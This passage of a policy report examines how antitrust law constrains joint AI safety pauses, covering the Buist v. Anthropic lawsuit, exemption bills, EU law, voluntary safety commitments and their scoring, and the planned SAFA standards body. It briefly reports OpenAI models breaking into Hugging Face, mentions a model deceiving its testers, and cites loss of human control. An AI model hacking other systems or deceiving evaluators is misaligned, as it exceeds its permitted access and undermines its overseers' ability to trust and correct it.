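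The legal risk depends on what the companies have promised each other. If each decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. The follower may still release its model in May, though. A signed agreement could stop that, but it could also be illegal per se.

Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Separate contracts do not always protect companies from liability. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising an agreement among book publishers on e-book prices, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

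The auditor's contracts could avoid much of this problem by requiring each company to stop only if its own model fails the test. Neither company would then have promised to stop because the other did. In the example, the follower would keep working after March. If its model were equally dangerous, it would fail the same test before May, and the follower would have to stop. By then, it could have spent up to two more months developing a dangerous model, which matters if the model can do harm during training.

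An effective pause needs firm promises, quick notice, inspection and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would help a plaintiff prove an agreement and its terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if companies can detect cheating quickly, so a vague pact, though easier to defend in court, is less likely to last.

OpenAI's charter contains an older promise with a similar problem. If a careful competitor comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) distinguishes between ceasing to compete, which OpenAI could decide on its own, and helping a rival, which would presumably require the rival's consent and therefore an agreement.

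### The request for a waiver

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC's majority thought the guidelines relied on outdated policy. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them. CEI, a free-market research group, complained that the agencies offered no replacement. The agencies later opened a public inquiry, and in July 2026 they were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

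When the old guidelines were withdrawn, frontier AI companies lost an explanation of how the agencies would judge their plans, but they had never had permission for a joint pause. The guidelines' general "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members had no more than 20 percent of the market, and the leading developers together have far more. It also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

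On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on slowing down. He wrote that the government could mediate, or could stay out of the talks and "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

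Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Both positions can be reasonable because they may concern different activities. Companies may need a waiver to agree to withhold a model, even if they can discuss how to test it without one. Public statements about "coordination" don't clearly distinguish the two.

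### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In Buist v. Anthropic, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

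In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails, and they call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. Stan notes that they do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

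The companies can answer that executives who express similar opinions about policy have not agreed to anything, but a court can find an agreement without a written contract. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to restrict cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired by going along with the plan, although there was no direct evidence that they had agreed with each other. Conditional commitments carry a similar risk. If a leader announces that it will pause if its rivals do, a plaintiff can call the announcement an offer and the rivals' pause an acceptance.

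The plaintiffs also have to prove a loss, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. Suppose a six-month delay made a subscription worth $1 a month less to ten million people. Together they would lose $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from one company, and federal law would not let that company make its rivals pay a share. If the leader had a one-in-ten chance of losing, its expected cost would be $18 million plus legal fees.

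That is a small sum for a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. But if subscribers each lost $10 a month, the damages would be $1.8 billion. An order to stop coordinating could matter more than either sum, because it could end useful safety work along with the slowdown. News outlets had not reported a ruling in the case by early December 2026.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond the waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei had requested in public. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation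 and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

Some members of Congress were more sympathetic. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from competition law. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, emphasises Chinese espionage. But the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also let companies agree to delay developing, training or releasing AI, though only if the delay addresses a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control.

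The companies would notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but they would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. An email in which an executive welcomed a pause because it protected the company's lead could defeat the company's defence. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

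Other parts of the bill are looser. It sets no time limit on a delay and keeps the companies' notices secret, so a small competitor might not learn why the largest developers had all postponed their models. Its explicit bans on price-fixing, market division and boycotts apply to information sharing but not to delays.

Representative Latta of Ohio offered a similar text in the House, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives). Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

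Supporters of an exemption think legal uncertainty prevents useful work. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the Senate bill would keep competition law from deterring legitimate cooperation. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, told the agencies that the harm appears mostly in collaborations that never happen. If so, the harm is hard to measure. Felstead offers one possible example. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, potentially because they feared scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones. They may also have wanted to protect their secrets.

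The weeks of talks that Lehane described suggest that companies will cooperate despite uncertainty when they want to, but do not show that the companies would have dared to sign an agreement to pause.

Opponents suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", and ProMarket warns that a coalition formed to defend against dangerous AI could become a front for a cartel. There is a strong economic reason for this suspicion, because a leader that pauses alone for three months may lose half of a six-month lead but keeps all of it if every rival pauses too. A joint pause therefore protects the leader's position whether or not it makes anyone safer.

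In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether AI companies needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

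The experts disagreed about how much existing law allows. Several thought the rule of reason could deal with genuine safety cooperation, but one doubted that courts could balance safety against harm to competition at all, given the ruling on the engineers' bidding ban. This disagreement may matter little for common tests, because a good standard can help buyers compare products, which benefits competition. A pause doesn't have that benefit, so new guidelines would have to cover pauses directly to reassure the companies taking part.

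### Routes that already exist

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, and lays out several options. One well-known option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The process can be slow, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health and safety requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter does not bind customers or state governments, so it would not have prevented a lawsuit like Buist.

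The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private lawsuits. Courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and a group that notifies the government in time faces single rather than triple damages. In the subscription example, that would reduce the maximum damages from $180 million to $60 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow temporary limits tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability.

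In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards organisations that follow the White House budget office's principles of openness, balance and appeals, but it did not give the same protection to the companies that take part. An AI standards body could therefore reduce its own legal risk by following these principles, but its members would still have to be careful about what they agreed in its meetings.

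Companies may be able to share some incident reports under the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from competition law. The exemption probably fits a report on how attackers stole a model better than one on a model that deceived its testers. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues that sharing information about AI threats has no equivalent protection, which is one reason for the new bill.

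The government can also organise an agreement itself under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president ask companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against competition lawsuits. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. A pause to protect dangerous models from theft might qualify, but a general slowdown would be harder to justify.

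Informal support from the White House does not exempt companies from antitrust law. Oil companies that jointly bought surplus gasoline in the 1930s to keep prices up later argued that government officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. A pact with the president may therefore not protect every agreement AI companies make to carry it out.

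A law requiring a pause would remove most of the problem, as Felstead notes, because companies that obey a legal duty have not conspired. Competitors can also lobby together for such a law, since the Supreme Court generally protects genuine attempts to influence legislation. A leader worried about the Sherman Act can therefore still ask for binding rules, publish its methods and help write tests.

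### European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Unlike the Sherman Act, it lists conditions under which a restrictive agreement is still lawful. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in the market.

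The EU also exempts some joint research automatically because it expects consumers to benefit from more effective research, according to the regulation quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). But competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and an agreement to limit output generally disqualifies them. A market leader would therefore usually have to show that its agreement met the treaty's conditions.

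In a 2021 case about car exhausts, the European Commission allowed carmakers to agree on a common technical part but not on a ceiling for how clean their cars would be. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had met to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tanks and shared work on software.

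In September 2026 the EU's competition chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so companies that sell the same models on both continents would need to satisfy both authorities before pausing together.

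## What AI companies have promised together and what they have done

Competition law has not stopped AI companies from making safety promises together. Since July 2023, they have made two sets of commitments to the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul, founded an industry association, and signed a European code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading AI model developers, have joined all of these. They can show that they have done more to keep their promises than most of the companies behind them, but all three have weakened the most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

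The table shows which of ten well-known companies joined each effort. It includes the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

| | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, by end of 2024 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | Planning SAFA | White House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
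| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Joined later | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. They would test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, study the harm AI might do to society, and use AI to help with problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple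 joined in July 2024. The promises were to last until laws covered the same subjects.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a follower whose next model was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 had no obligations for that model. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, but neither text made anyone responsible for checking compliance.

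In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

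The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple last with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because it had promised to publish information on only one of the eight subjects. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about security. But rewards for reporting flaws work only if people know about them, and eight companies scored zero on those as well. Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. Every company described what its models could do, but it would have done that anyway to sell them.

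Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association, in the same month as the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks and helps its members share information about risks. Its six members ranked highest in the study, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Some of them earned a point for sharing information simply because they were members, but that was only one of 30 questions and explains little of the gap.

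The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or companies that already did the work may have founded it. There is a similar gap between the companies that signed in July 2023, which averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September, which averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect an explanation like the second one, that the promises were closer to what the early signers already did. Inflection, which signed early but was not in the Forum, scored only 37 percent.

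### Red lines from Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Each company would set its own limits on risk and not develop or release a model it could not keep within them. The signers included Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt the most dangerous models but said regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

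The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to deliver everything they had promised. Some of these companies were only late. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, but two of them, Nvidia and Magic, had joined after the original 16, so six of the 16 had still not published one.

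*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere, the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 54 percent, 20 points more than Anthropic.

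Each company set its own limits, which makes them hard to compare. OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse of its models, xAI sets the limit at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. No company says how high a chance of such a disaster it would accept. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for their biggest decisions, including whether to pause, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

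xAI's written limit is stricter than OpenAI's, but xAI was less strict in practice. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on hacking ability in an earlier draft of the framework. xAI left those limits out of the final version, which it published in August.

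### A code with a regulator behind it

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their safety frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so somebody outside the company reads them. The three market leaders signed in the summer of 2025, as did Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, mainly because it thought the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

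Meta still seems to have responded to the law behind the code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Fines of that size may encourage a company to publish its test results, but they would not make it delay a model that could earn $10 million a week.

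### Whether the leaders did better

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows those grades beside the results of the two earlier studies. A dash means the study did not cover the company.

| | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, percent | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks, percent | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, out of 4 |
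|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 34 | 2.66 |
| Google | 77 | 20 | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 | – |
| Meta | 67 | 21 | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 | – |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 | – |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 | – |
| xAI | – | 16 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three studies, and Google leads in two. Google's framework scored slightly below Meta's because its wording was vaguer and it contained less about how a disaster might unfold.

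All three studies depend heavily on what companies publish, which favours large companies with staff to write reports. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several of its graders share its worries. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. But Mistral had also promised a safety framework in Seoul, and the institute was still telling it to publish one in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline. The institute also found no framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

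In the earlier example of two unequal companies, the leader had to be more than 80 percent sure that its follower would keep a safety standard before keeping it too. Companies outside the Forum could show that they had done only about two-fifths of what they promised the White House. That score is not a probability, but a leader that read the studies would have little reason to be 80 percent sure of its follower.

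The leaders' own record is weaker on promises that are harder to keep. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn theirs. These four companies hold the top four places in the institute's index. Testing a model and publishing the results takes money and staff, while a company that pauses could lose its lead.

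OpenAI may have faced this choice in July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident crossed that level, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The company shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. Axios reported that Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI may have been keeping its promise or making an ordinary repair. Nobody outside the company could tell which, because OpenAI both set the limit and judged whether its models had crossed it.

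### A petition from the staff

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, such as ways to check that everyone had slowed. They were most concerned about AI that designs its own successors.

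No company promised anything in the petition, and it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The petition is useful evidence of what senior people at rival companies believe, including people at Meta, whose head opposed a coordinated slowdown seven weeks later.

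The government held up the two leading companies' models that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The plan for SAFA grew out of Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a federally supervised standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Rivals including Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

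The White House considered a version that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the new body too. Although the SEC is a financial regulator, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate work to a self-regulatory body and oversee it, according to Fortune (2026). Officials drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. 李 attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may be right, since the two men took their objections to the president.

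Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By late September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. SAFA would support outside tests, write rules for incident reports, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, people familiar with the plan told The Information.

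Wang and colleagues found the 2023 promises so vague that they had to write their own definitions before they could score any company. If SAFA defined what protecting model weights means, a company could no longer choose whichever interpretation was easiest to meet.

Much else was undecided, including whether SAFA would run its own tests. Some planners wanted it to because they doubted that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had the resources to run them all. The candidates for SAFA's top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and advisers to President Trump and President Biden, but the planners had not yet approached all of them.

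SAFA would also write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, so its founders would help decide which of their rivals it covers. The founders expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him on the rules: "The dispute is over who writes them." Cohere's own safety framework scored lowest of the twelve, but that does not make Gomez wrong about who should write the rules.

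One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by setting up another organisation.

### How FINRA makes brokers obey

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses the people who sell securities, and settles disputes. Its members' fees pay for this work (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). In these respects, it resembles what the AI companies have in mind.

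But American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or expel it, and an expelled firm has to stop doing business with the public. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA itself for failing to do its job.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
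|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly every firm that trades for the public | Nobody at first, later every developer of a frontier model sold in the US | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | A federal agency | None |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Undecided |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of the right to do business | Loss of the US market, once review became compulsory | Not set out |

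A developer expelled from SAFA could still release its model the next day. Expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments cared about SAFA's approval. In the earlier example, the follower gained $6 million a year by cutting corners, so a certificate that brought it $2 million in extra sales would not be enough to make it stop.

FINRA's history shows one way to make voluntary membership work. Brokers could legally stay out of its predecessor until 1983, but Congress had let members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made it harder for outsiders to compete. Congress has given AI companies no such permission, so a similar agreement among SAFA's members could be an illegal boycott.

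Nguyen and colleagues identify two further problems with copying FINRA. First, AI companies now choose whether and when outsiders test their models, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Unless a standards body has a right to see the models, it can evaluate only what the companies show it. The second problem is industry money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only neutral money to fund the work of defining "safe".

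Compulsory membership and a government supervisor do not guarantee success either. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and the SEC supervised it, but neither uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008. Without either feature, however, SAFA would resemble the Frontier Model Forum with more detailed rules.

### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, five days after the report about SAFA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with President Trump. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give their safety staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promised to accept outside evaluation and to have an independent committee of each board review the company's progress. Duball reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that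 nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had helped stop the federal watchdog, and xAI, which had never joined the Forum. Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, were not among the six companies.

In early December the companies agreed on dates, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists from a White House statement. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

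In January, anyone will be able to check whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor, whereas compliance with the 2023 commitments was harder to check. But the carmakers' pledge on automatic brakes also specified how well the brakes had to work and what share of cars had to have them. Here each company sets its own minimum standards, and it could hire an auditor on the last day of the year and show it very little. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators at work, so they need to do little more to meet the December deadline, though the other four may have more to do. It is also unclear what a safety audit of Nvidia should cover, since it mainly makes chips. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for giving the same duties to companies in different businesses.

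The accord may still have more force than its wording suggests. The government had already held back models made by two of the signers that summer, so a company that missed the dates would put its next release at risk. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the meeting as a vice chair of the government's AI task force. He had been sceptical of the companies' request for an exemption from competition law.

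### What each company has actually chosen

Google is the best example of a company that joined early. It helped found the Forum, signed every agreement, and proposed the standards body through Hassabis. But its own rules are less firm than the ones it wants for the industry. The Future of Life Institute could not work out who at Google DeepMind, apart from its senior executives, could stop a release.

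OpenAI also joins early and asks for a law, though its proposal would let the developer make the final decision on a release. Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI would slow down, but outsiders cannot check whether it does without seeing its research. The institute wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. More damaging evidence comes from a New York Times report, cited by Duball, that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face.

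Anthropic acts alone first and then asks for binding law, but it also joins the industry's joint commitments. It has the highest grade in the institute's index and gave evaluators access before its rivals did. Its conduct has not always matched its words. It withdrew its promise to pause, and it circulated a bill in Congress that was weaker than the law Amodei has called for.

Meta has mostly waited, though it joined the efforts of 2023 and 2024. It then refused the European code and opposed a coordinated slowdown, before signing an accord that let each company set its own standards. This fits Zuckerberg's view that companies should fix their own problems. Still, Meta has done more than some companies. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index between December 2025 and July 2026, and its framework describes possible disasters in more detail than most companies' frameworks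 do. Nvidia takes much the same position as Meta but has less at stake, because the rules would apply mainly to its customers.

The gap between words and conduct is widest at xAI, which in practice is waiting rather than joining. Elon Musk, who controls the company, publicly supported both Hassabis's plan and Amodei's call for a slowdown, but privately raised concerns about the plan with Trump. Over the same seven months, xAI fell from fourth to seventh place, with a failing grade, and the institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

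Microsoft and Amazon joined early and have since let others take the lead. Cohere and Mistral signed in Seoul and now object to rules written by larger rivals. Their complaint is fair, but it would be more convincing if Mistral had published its framework and Cohere had written a stronger one.
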